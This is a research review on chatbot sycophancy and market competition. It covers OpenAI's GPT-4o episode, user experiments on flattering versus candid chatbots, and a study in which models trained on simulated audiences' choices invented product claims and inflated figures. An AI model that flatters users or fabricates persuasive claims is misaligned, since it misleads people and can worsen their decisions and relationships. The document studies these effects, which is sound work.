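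In December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo. The Wall Street Journal saw it, so its contents are better established than those of the earlier memo, which employees described. *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that Altman asked for better personalisation, more speed and reliability, and the ability to answer a wider range of questions. Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, and its newest model had beaten OpenAI's on several benchmarks. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) adds that Altman wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks.

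OpenAI's "code red" was less exceptional than it sounds. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said OpenAI had declared one before when it wanted everybody to concentrate on one goal.

Most of the memo's demands seem to serve users. People benefit from a faster, more reliable chatbot that can answer more questions, and Google had gained ground partly by releasing a more capable model. Delaying advertising also postponed a reason for OpenAI to keep people talking to the chatbot. In these respects, competition was pushing OpenAI to do what defenders of competition would expect.

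Personalisation could help or harm users, and the Journal's reporting gives some cause for concern. In a post named after the article, the blogger ziyunli quotes a passage on how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o with "user signals" of the kind Altman mentioned in his memo. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. People involved in the training said early versions trained heavily on this data showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. The small model that Singh and colleagues trained on Arena data had also won far more comparisons without doing better in an academic exam. GPT-4o's popularity led engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

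According to these sources, success with users had established the habit before Google became a serious threat. The memo suggests that OpenAI turned to the same kind of data again when it did. The memo doesn't show how much weight the company gave that data, or what other signals it used to restrain flattery.

ChatGPT's growth was back above 10% a month by early February 2026, according to Business Today's *After ‘code red’, OpenAI sees 10% ChatGPT growth, readies new model*, which cited a CNBC report on an internal OpenAI message. By then, OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, while Anthropic was trying to win customers by promising to keep its own chatbot ad-free.

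### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day, though developers could still use them through OpenAI's paid programming interface, according to VentureBeat. Platformer judged the new model clearly better at coding, creative writing and other tasks, but VentureBeat reported that some early users complained of basic errors in maths and logic.

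Under the hashtag #keep4o, people posted petitions and described losing a colleague, a companion or a friend. Within days Altman announced that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could go back to GPT-4o. He said in the announcement, which Willison reproduced, that OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep older models, so subscribers could help keep the model in service by using it.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces the six months of GPT-4o's reprieve. In September 2025, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had chosen. This angered people who were paying for GPT-4o. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model, and did so on 13 February.

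Few people were still using GPT-4o. OpenAI put the share at 0.1% of users, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Applying the same percentage to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 gives 800,000. If the total includes the many free users who couldn't select GPT-4o, the percentage understates its popularity among people who could. Most people also seem to use whatever model they are given. According to Altman, before GPT-5 fewer than 1% of free users and only 7% of Plus users used a reasoning model on a given day.

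*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that campaigners wrote in the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both. More than half fitted none of the study's categories. The posts came from just 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief for an audience.

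Lai also found that many people objected to having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or fair treatment (27.7% against 14.9%). The proportion was 51.6% among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", though there were only 31 such posts. Some of this link may come from the wording, because complaining about losing a choice is already close to complaining about a right. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice weren't significantly more likely to use the language of grief and friendship.

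Wu collected a much larger set, 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing the changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or the relationship | 36.7% |
| The style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
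| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a shared history of work | 11.4% |

These are percentages of posts, not people, and the average account wrote about ten posts. Wu sorted the posts with a language model, GPT-4o mini. A person and five models independently sorted 200 posts by reason and agreed moderately well, but checks on the rest of the analysis are unfinished.

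Few users discussed leaving. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, including other companies' chatbots, and Lai also found few accounts of people switching. Many users described GPT-4o as a particular individual who existed only on OpenAI's system. One user who had named a persona Rui wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". A rival can't easily use better advice to win over someone who feels this way.

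### Served or won over

The campaigners had better grounds for their judgement than a Chatbot Arena visitor who votes after one answer. Many had used GPT-4o for months and then tried its replacement. They wanted the model back even though OpenAI had already told the public that it had been sycophantic. They were not asking for HH, which was fully in service for only a few days and was hated by many users. One creative professional in Lai's sample called the loss "a huge blow to business", and another user said GPT-4o had rescued them from anxiety and depression. This is at least some evidence that the model served their real interests.

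The opposing reading starts from how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. The company had relied on people's preferences, and their preference for flattering answers had already misled it once. Months of use may also strengthen people's attachment without making them better judges of it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)* interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

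That warning matters because the hope that competition will protect people depends on their willingness to drop an AI system that treats them badly. A campaign by users could keep GPT-4o in service without any planning by the model, and OpenAI's training had favoured answers that users liked.

Little of the evidence of harm concerns the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI and MIT had earlier surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although unhappy people may use it more. Neither Lai nor Wu measured whether the people who wanted GPT-4o back were better off with it.

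Both readings can be true of the same person. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) judge harm by comparing a user's life with an AI companion to life without it and to life with a more responsibly designed one. A lonely user may be better off with GPT-4o than with no chatbot, but worse off than she would be with an equally warm chatbot that told her when she was wrong. The campaign offers evidence about the first comparison. For the second, most users could compare GPT-4o only with GPT-5, which they found cold.

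OpenAI has since tried to supply the warmth separately. Fortune reports that the company took the feedback about GPT-4o into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose users can choose a friendly style and adjust the warmth and enthusiasm. In GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI also cut back on what TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* calls "teaser-style" phrasing.

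A fair test would give former GPT-4o users that model and a warm but candid one, without saying which is which, and check months later how the users' lives had gone. Outside researchers can no longer run this test with the version people fought for, because OpenAI withdrew the continually updated GPT-4o from its programming interface on 17 February 2026. Wu notes that the latest fixed copy OpenAI still offers there dates from November 2024.

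## Experiments in which people choose between flattering and neutral chatbots

Researchers can test whether people prefer flattering chatbots by randomly assigning them chatbots that differ only in how much they flatter. The objection that AI systems will compete through flattery depends on the answer, because a company gains nothing from flattery if users prefer a candid chatbot. People preferred the flattering chatbot in two sets of experiments, but in another they liked a chatbot slightly less when it flattered them more than usual.

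### Chatbots that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often existing models approve of people's actions. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

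The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much average ratings changed in the first and third experiments when the chatbot approved rather than disapproved.

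| Participant's rating | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in its competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving replies. So the chatbot that people rated higher made them less likely to repair the relationship, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

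Participants also had trouble recognising the flattery. They described the approving chatbot as objective, fair or honest about as often as the disapproving one. In the second experiment, people who were told the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told it came from a human, but it swayed their judgement just as much. People who mistake agreement for impartial judgement are in the same position as the unwarned user in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues.

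However, the disapproving chatbot was a poor stand-in for a candid competitor. In an earlier version of the paper, released under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed one chatbot in the live conversations to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second chatbot therefore condemned people whatever they had done, and any who had behaved well were right to rate it lower. The imagined disputes don't have this problem, because the forum had already judged the person to be at fault.

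Neither kind of experiment included a neutral chatbot. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Their approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so the live experiment shows that people prefer a typical chatbot to one that tells them they were wrong, although no participant tried both.

### A choice among three

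Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people choose directly between chatbots in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, which reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total. In the last study, 500 people each described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it for three turns with each of three chatbots, which were labeled only as Models A, B and C and presented in random order.

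All three chatbots were versions of GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and the challenging one questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. Language models tend to be sycophantic even without instructions to be, so the researchers had a model edit each of the neutral chatbot's replies to remove any remaining validation.

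More than half of participants (54.6%) said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

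The theorem about competing providers assumes that users choose whichever provider benefits them most. Here the most popular chatbot was no more useful, even according to the people who chose it. But feeling understood is also a benefit, and some of these people may have needed comfort more than advice. The neutral chatbot may also have lost votes because the editing made it less pleasant, and three turns gave users little time to see the value of good advice.

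The remaining 45.4% (227 of the 500 people) preferred one of the other two chatbots. A company that could offer only one of the three would probably choose the sycophantic one, but this minority is large enough to sustain a candid competitor, provided that people can find it and tell it apart from the rest.

Two of the earlier studies help explain the choice. In one, 228 people rated understanding, care and validation as much more important to get from someone close to them than from an AI, but they wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the other, 391 people discussed a situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher for understanding, validation and giving them certainty, but not for practical advice. The sycophantic chatbot was better at providing the support that people had said they mainly wanted from friends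 and family.

### Three weeks of flattering advice

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned most participants to have 12 conversations with one of the three chatbots, and the rest to a group that didn't use one. Participants picked from topics in which someone was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could do some damage.

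Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those who used the neutral one. They also felt more understood, and increasingly so over the three weeks, although the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between their inclination to ask the chatbot and to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than the same gap among the neutral chatbot's users.

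Users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent just as much time with other people. Users of the neutral chatbot felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while the difference was only 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic chatbot. In a separate study of 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them, and left them with less need to talk the matter through with anyone else.

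A difference of 0.19 points is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory. They don't know whether the effect would grow or level off over months. But the harm is troubling for defenders of competition because it appears in a different part of the user's life from the chatbot. Someone who starts to find her sister less understanding is unlikely to blame the chatbot or give it a worse rating.

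### Advice that flattered and still informed

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied what people do after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. They gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and rating a public policy. Most of the decisions affected how much the participants earned.

In one task, a participant had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenters would double whatever she sent, but there was a 10% chance it would be lost. She first said whether she was leaning towards sending a little or a lot. She then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes first. The chatbot was either a baseline version designed to resemble ChatGPT or one with an added instruction to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning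 towards.

Even the baseline chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported what the participant was already inclined to do, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. The baseline chatbot also tended to agree with people and flatter them in all 30 tasks.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared the choices of people who initially leaned opposite ways to see whether the chatbots pushed them further apart. Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the baseline chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged. Of 249 researchers who predicted the baseline chatbot's effect, 82.3% expected it to widen the gap.

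Their explanation is that the chatbot informed people as well as flattering them. If 62% of its arguments support the user, the other 38% are more likely to be new to her. Someone inclined to keep her $3 has already thought of reasons to keep it, so she learns more from hearing that the stranger would get twice what she gives up.

In the tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. In the other tasks, moving away from one's first inclination isn't necessarily an improvement, so the narrower gap alone doesn't prove that people chose better. The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their choices but seemed to reduce their errors by less, although this difference wasn't always statistically significant.

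After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot's usefulness and their enjoyment from 1 to 5. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation, and one of these choices counted for a randomly chosen 1% of participants. Conlon and Schwardmann also randomly varied the underlying model, so the effect of more flattery can be compared with that of a better model.

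| Participant's response | More flattery | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

The effects of flattery are tiny, and the 1.5-point drop is only weak evidence of a real difference. But none of the three measures gave a company a reason to add flattery. A company would have gained far more by supplying the newer model, which is what defenders of competition would hope for.

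### Why the results differ

The results conflict much less when we consider which chatbots each study compared. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one from which they had removed as much validation as they could. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary sycophantic chatbot with an extreme one. Both results make sense if people's liking for a chatbot rises with flattery up to roughly the usual amount, then levels off or falls.

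*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In the other, 198 people got feedback on two emails they had written.

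When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. They didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

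This fits a preference that rises and then flattens, but each study had only about 50 people per version, too few to detect differences as small as those Conlon and Schwardmann found. People who used the accurate version also didn't end up with better emails. At least for this task, users may have lost little by preferring a more agreeable chatbot.

The subject of the conversation probably also matters. A participant who earns a bonus for estimating a tax bill correctly has a reason to want criticism. Someone asking about a quarrel with a friend earns no bonus for being right, and there is often no correct answer to check. Flattery should therefore appeal less to the participant estimating the tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more eager to consult a chatbot on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones.

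The baseline chatbot moved people away from their first inclinations about as much in moral tasks as in other tasks. But the moral tasks mostly involved small sums and strangers, or hypothetical policies, and none required people to admit they had treated a friend badly. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity or pride is at stake. Such conversations are common. In a survey cited by Cheng and colleagues, nearly half of American adults under 30 said they had asked an AI for relationship advice.

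The researchers also measured preference in different ways. Cheng and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the only chatbot they had tried. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chose between the chatbot they had just used and an unspecified different one, and about 65% kept the one they had used. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment most resembled competition between chatbots, because participants tried all three before choosing. But no participant in any of these experiments had to pay for a chatbot or give up one that already had information about them, so the results can't be used to predict market shares.

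### The amount of flattery users like best

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether companies are making their models more sycophantic. They sent 60 standard opening messages, two for each task, to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the more flattering version.

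The earliest models flattered people somewhat less than later ones. Since 2024, flattery has increased so slightly that the increase could be due to chance. Even if it is real, models would take about ten years at that rate to become as sycophantic as the more sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much validation as users like best, which they call the users' "bliss point".

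If they are right, competition doesn't push companies to flatter people without limit. A company would lose users by flattering them more or less than they prefer. The hypothetical contest between service and charm reached an equilibrium in the same way.

A stable level of sycophancy can still be bad for users, because the level they like best may be higher than the one that serves them best. Suppose people most enjoy advice in which 62% of the arguments support them, but would make their best decisions at 50%. Competition would then keep every company near 62%, and a company that tried 50% would lose customers for giving better advice. Advice would remain worse than it could be, but it wouldn't keep getting worse. It's unclear whether this describes real chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a version less sycophantic than their baseline, so they can't say whether people would have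 made better decisions with it or liked it less.

Models could also have stayed at the same level because companies have been deliberately holding flattery back, as OpenAI promised to do after the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In that case, a company under pressure could relax its rules and win users. The survey of models can't show whether companies were restraining flattery or simply giving users what they like. It also covered only the first reply to messages about economic decisions, but flattery may build up over a long conversation about someone's marriage.

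The preferred level of flattery is also an average, and individuals differ. In the experiment with three chatbots, some people chose the one that argued with them. As companies let users adjust a chatbot's style, or adjust it for them, each person can get the amount of flattery she likes best. The average user's distaste for excess then doesn't protect someone who wants a lot of it. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from their results that a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, and that developers will have to change the models themselves.

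The level of flattery people prefer may also depend on how it comes across. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Sun and Wang (2026) found a chatbot gained trust when it agreed with people without flattering them. According to another summary of the same experiment, agreement combined with a very friendly manner reduced trust because people found it insincere. In the preference experiments, researchers told the chatbots to be sycophantic, which tends to produce obvious flattery. Users might welcome more flattery if a developer made it subtler.

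### Users who notice

People who use a chatbot for months have more chances to notice its flattery than a participant who uses one for four minutes. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, from the second half of 2025. They searched for words associated with sycophancy, so their sample over-represents people who had noticed it and can't be used to estimate how many users do.

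Some of these people had devised their own tests. One proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it endorsed them all. Others asked the same question in different ways and got contradictory answers, or showed Claude or Gemini work that ChatGPT had praised and got criticism. Being able to compare companies' chatbots is a benefit of competition, since a monopolist's customers would have no other company's chatbot to try.

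Users' judgement wasn't always reliable. One user remembered GPT-4o's April release as objective and complained that the model became too agreeable after May, although OpenAI had withdrawn its April update for being sycophantic.

Many users tried to fix the chatbot before abandoning it. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions for reducing sycophancy. People told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, or worded questions to hide the answer they wanted. One advised asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than whether a banana had made you ill. Others learned to skip over the compliments. Because these users remain customers, a company won't detect their dissatisfaction if it only tracks how many people leave.

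Some users did leave. One moved to Grok and was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude. Another gave up personal conversations with AI after coming to see its warmth as manipulation. A third had believed in a project because ChatGPT encouraged it, but abandoned the project after realising how little that encouragement meant. Noshin and colleagues give examples of switching but don't count how often it happened, so it is unknown how many users chatbots lose through flattery.

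Other users wanted the affirmation. Positive feelings about sycophancy were about as common in the discussions as negative ones, at roughly 10% and 9.5%, although both figures are estimates from matching lists of words. Some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma said that ChatGPT's support had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. A more critical chatbot might have served them worse. Other users warned that isolated people were also the most likely to become dependent on ChatGPT.

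Dissatisfied users who leave also change the evidence a company learns from. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, of whom 55 like being flattered and 45 don't. If 20 of the 45 switch to a candid rival, the share who like flattery rises from 55% to 69%, and the company's next A/B test will favour flattery more strongly than the last. The rival will gain 20 users who rate candour highly. People who dislike flattery would then do better under competition than with a single provider, but those who stayed with the first chatbot might get more flattery than before.

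## Models trained to win over simulated audiences

In the preference experiments, researchers decided beforehand how flattering each chatbot would be. A company can instead train a model on its audience's choices, which shifts the model toward whatever the audience likes. Several research groups have tried this with language models simulating the audience, because collecting thousands of choices from real people would be slow and expensive.

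In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small models to sell products, win votes and attract "likes". In most cases the models became somewhat more popular and somewhat more misleading. The title alludes to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which named races to the bottom after a biblical god said to have demanded child sacrifice (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*).

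### Three contests and an audience of film characters

Each contest began with a real text. For the sales task, the model wrote a one-paragraph pitch from an Amazon description of an electronics product. For the election task, it turned a candidate's biography into a short campaign speech, and for the social media task, it turned a news article into a post. El and Zou used 1,024 texts per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions for all three tasks required the model to stay faithful to the source.

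The model wrote two versions for each source text, reasoning privately before each one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each member wrote thoughts about the two versions and chose one to buy, vote for or "like".

The audience saw only the two versions and not the source, so it could not check their claims. The simulated customers also had to buy one of the two products, and never found out whether it matched the pitch. These are the conditions that give charm the greatest advantage in the invented contest between service and charm.

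El and Zou trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are small enough that all the experiments together took about 75 hours of computing on single high-end chips. They used two training methods. The first, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the version that most of the audience preferred and discards the other. It then adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

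*L*(RFT) = −average of log *π*(*m*\* | *a*)

Here *a* is the source text, *m*\* is the winning version together with the reasoning that led to it, and *π*(*m*\* | *a*) is the probability that the model would write *m*\* when given *a*. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the winning version's contribution to the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61. Whole paragraphs have far smaller probabilities, but the principle is the same. Training to reduce this loss makes the model more likely to write text like the winning versions. A version that won by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that won unanimously.

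The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the audience members wrote:

*L*(TFB) = *L*(RFT) − *λ* × average of [log *π*(*t*₁ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂) + … + log *π*(*t*₂₀ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)]

The *t*'s are the 20 audience members' written thoughts about the two versions, *m*₁ and *m*₂. *λ* sets how much these predictions matter, and El and Zou use a value of 1. If several customers write that they like to know what a product is made of, rejection fine-tuning would show the model only which pitch won, while text feedback would also teach it why.

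Neither formula has a term for accuracy, so only the instruction to be faithful and whatever honesty the model had already learned discouraged it from making things up.

### How a watch case became silicone

One of the products was a protective case for the Garmin Fenix 5X, a sports watch. Before training, the model's pitch told customers to protect their watch and didn't mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch described the case as "made from high-quality materials", which is vague enough to be hard to disprove. After training with text feedback, the pitch praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentions silicone.

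The model had no evidence that the case was silicone, though it may well be, since many are. A customer would reasonably read the claim as a fact from the manufacturer. El and Zou point out that American law forbids deceptive sales practices, so a seller that used such a pitch could be liable.

Training produced similar changes in the other tasks. One untrained model introduced a congressional candidate as a "defender of our Constitution", and both trained versions had him opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, the model trained with text feedback changed the article's "at least 78" deaths to 80.

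To count such cases, El and Zou had a larger model, GPT-4o, answer a question, which they call a probe, about each text. The misrepresentation probe covers unfair or deceptive trade practices, and the populism probe covers charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". Another covers encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. The disinformation probe covers only numbers or quantitative claims that are missing from the source, so it would flag a correct figure that the model added and miss a false statement without a number.

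People checked 20 examples for each probe and agreed with GPT-4o on 16 for the unsafe encouragement probe and 18 for every other probe.

### Win rates and rates of misbehaviour

El and Zou report success as an "excess win rate", the number of percentage points above 50% that a trained model scores against its untrained version. A model with an excess of 5.93 won 55.93% of its contests. The table gives the full win rates.

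| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.08% | 50.52% | 56.26% | 55.93% |
| Elections | 52.41% | 53.04% | 54.16% | 54.87% |
| Social media | 55.44% | 57.51% | 52.82% | 52.43% |

The abstract reports the best sales result as a "6.3% increase in sales". But every simulated customer bought exactly one product regardless of the pitches, so total sales couldn't rise. The gain came only from customers choosing the trained Llama model's pitches over the untrained model's.

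The next table shows how often the probes flagged each model's texts, averaged over three runs of the probe.

| Flagged behaviour | Qwen: untrained / rejection fine-tuning / text feedback | Llama: untrained / rejection fine-tuning / text feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91% / 1.43% / 1.27% | 2.28% / 2.41% / 2.60% |
| Populism (elections) | 26.69% / 30.01% / 29.87% | 23.02% / 24.45% / 24.97% |
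| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70% / 6.97% / 7.23% | 5.08% / 6.41% / 6.41% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66% / 3.97% / 4.79% | 7.78% / 6.64% / 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.60% / 1.69% / 1.86% | 0.98% / 1.24% / 1.37% |

Most rates rose, but large relative increases can come from very few texts. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance. Qwen also gained almost no customers. The increase in its social media disinformation is clearer, from about 17 posts to 49 with text feedback. Llama's disinformation fell with the same training, from about 80 posts to 57, although its posts won more "likes".

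The abstract, which El and Zou kept for the version accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines these results misleadingly. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the deception figure comes from text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation (22.3%) and populism (12.5%), although Qwen gained only 2.4 points under the same training. The social media figures all describe Qwen with text feedback, which won 7.5 points more and produced 188.6% more disinformation, but the abstract omits Llama's decrease. In a comment on Language Log, a reader who is an editor objected to the "spurious precision" of such figures.

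The 14.0% also comes almost entirely from one of the probe's three runs. In that run, the probe flagged 1.76% of Llama's pitches before training and 2.73% after text feedback. In each of the other two runs, it flagged 2.54% both before and after.

El and Zou also report that success and misbehaviour were strongly correlated in 8 of 10 comparisons. Each of these correlations is based on at most three data points, one for the untrained model and one for each training method, so a strong correlation is easy to get.

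El and Zou repeated everything with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. On average, populism rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but disinformation in elections didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. El and Zou conclude that the increases in populism and misrepresentation are robust and that the other effects depend on the audience. They suggest that populist language and exaggerated marketing appeal to all kinds of people, which would explain why both increases appeared with both audiences.

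### What persuaded the real customers

El and Zou also tested whether the sales training worked on people. They recruited 40 participants, 38 of whom passed the attention checks, to compare pitches for 49 products. One pitch in each pair came from the untrained Llama and the other from Llama trained with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

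The result supports using simulated customers, at least for this task. It is less certain than the published calculation suggests, because the calculation treats the 925 choices as independent even though each person made about 25 of them. The participants also spent no money and only said which description would make them more likely to buy.

The result for the 49 trained pitches doesn't show that deception won the audience over. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two pitches would have contained a misrepresentation. In the simulation, Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 points. It would have risen by only 1.3 points if Llama had won every contest in which the probe flagged its pitch, instead of half of them. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggerations too mild for the probe to flag. El and Zou acknowledge that a simulated audience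 may favour text that resembles its own style.

A seller might therefore be able to remove the false claims and keep most of the new customers. In that case, competition wouldn't force anyone to lie. Facebook similarly lost no engagement when it stopped rewarding angry reactions. But sellers would still need a reason to look for the false claims, because training on customers' choices doesn't reveal them.

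### Rivalry or optimisation

During training, the model's text competed only against another version written by the same model. A company with no competitors could make the same kind of comparison by A/B testing two pitches for its only product. *Moloch's Bargain* therefore shows what can happen when a developer optimises a model for an audience's choices, but does not establish whether competition with rivals makes the effects worse.

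To find out whether having rivals makes trained sellers more misleading, researchers could train one seller whose customers either buy from it or walk away, train several others whose customers choose among them, and compare how often the sellers mislead people. El and Zou did not include a seller without rivals. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) makes a similar comparison with 12 leading models, each running a business both alone and among competitors. It doesn't train them for competitive success, so its design separates the effect of having rivals from the effect of such training.

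Telling models that they are competing can be enough to change how they talk. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) had groups of models debate with and without a prompt that stressed competition. The prompt made them more aggressive and inflammatory, and they praised their own contributions more. When it was removed, the only such behavior was a little self-praise. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then first on LMArena's leaderboard, was the most competitive, and ChatGPT-4o, notorious for flattering its users, was the least. A model's hostility to its rivals may therefore be a poor guide to how it treats its users.

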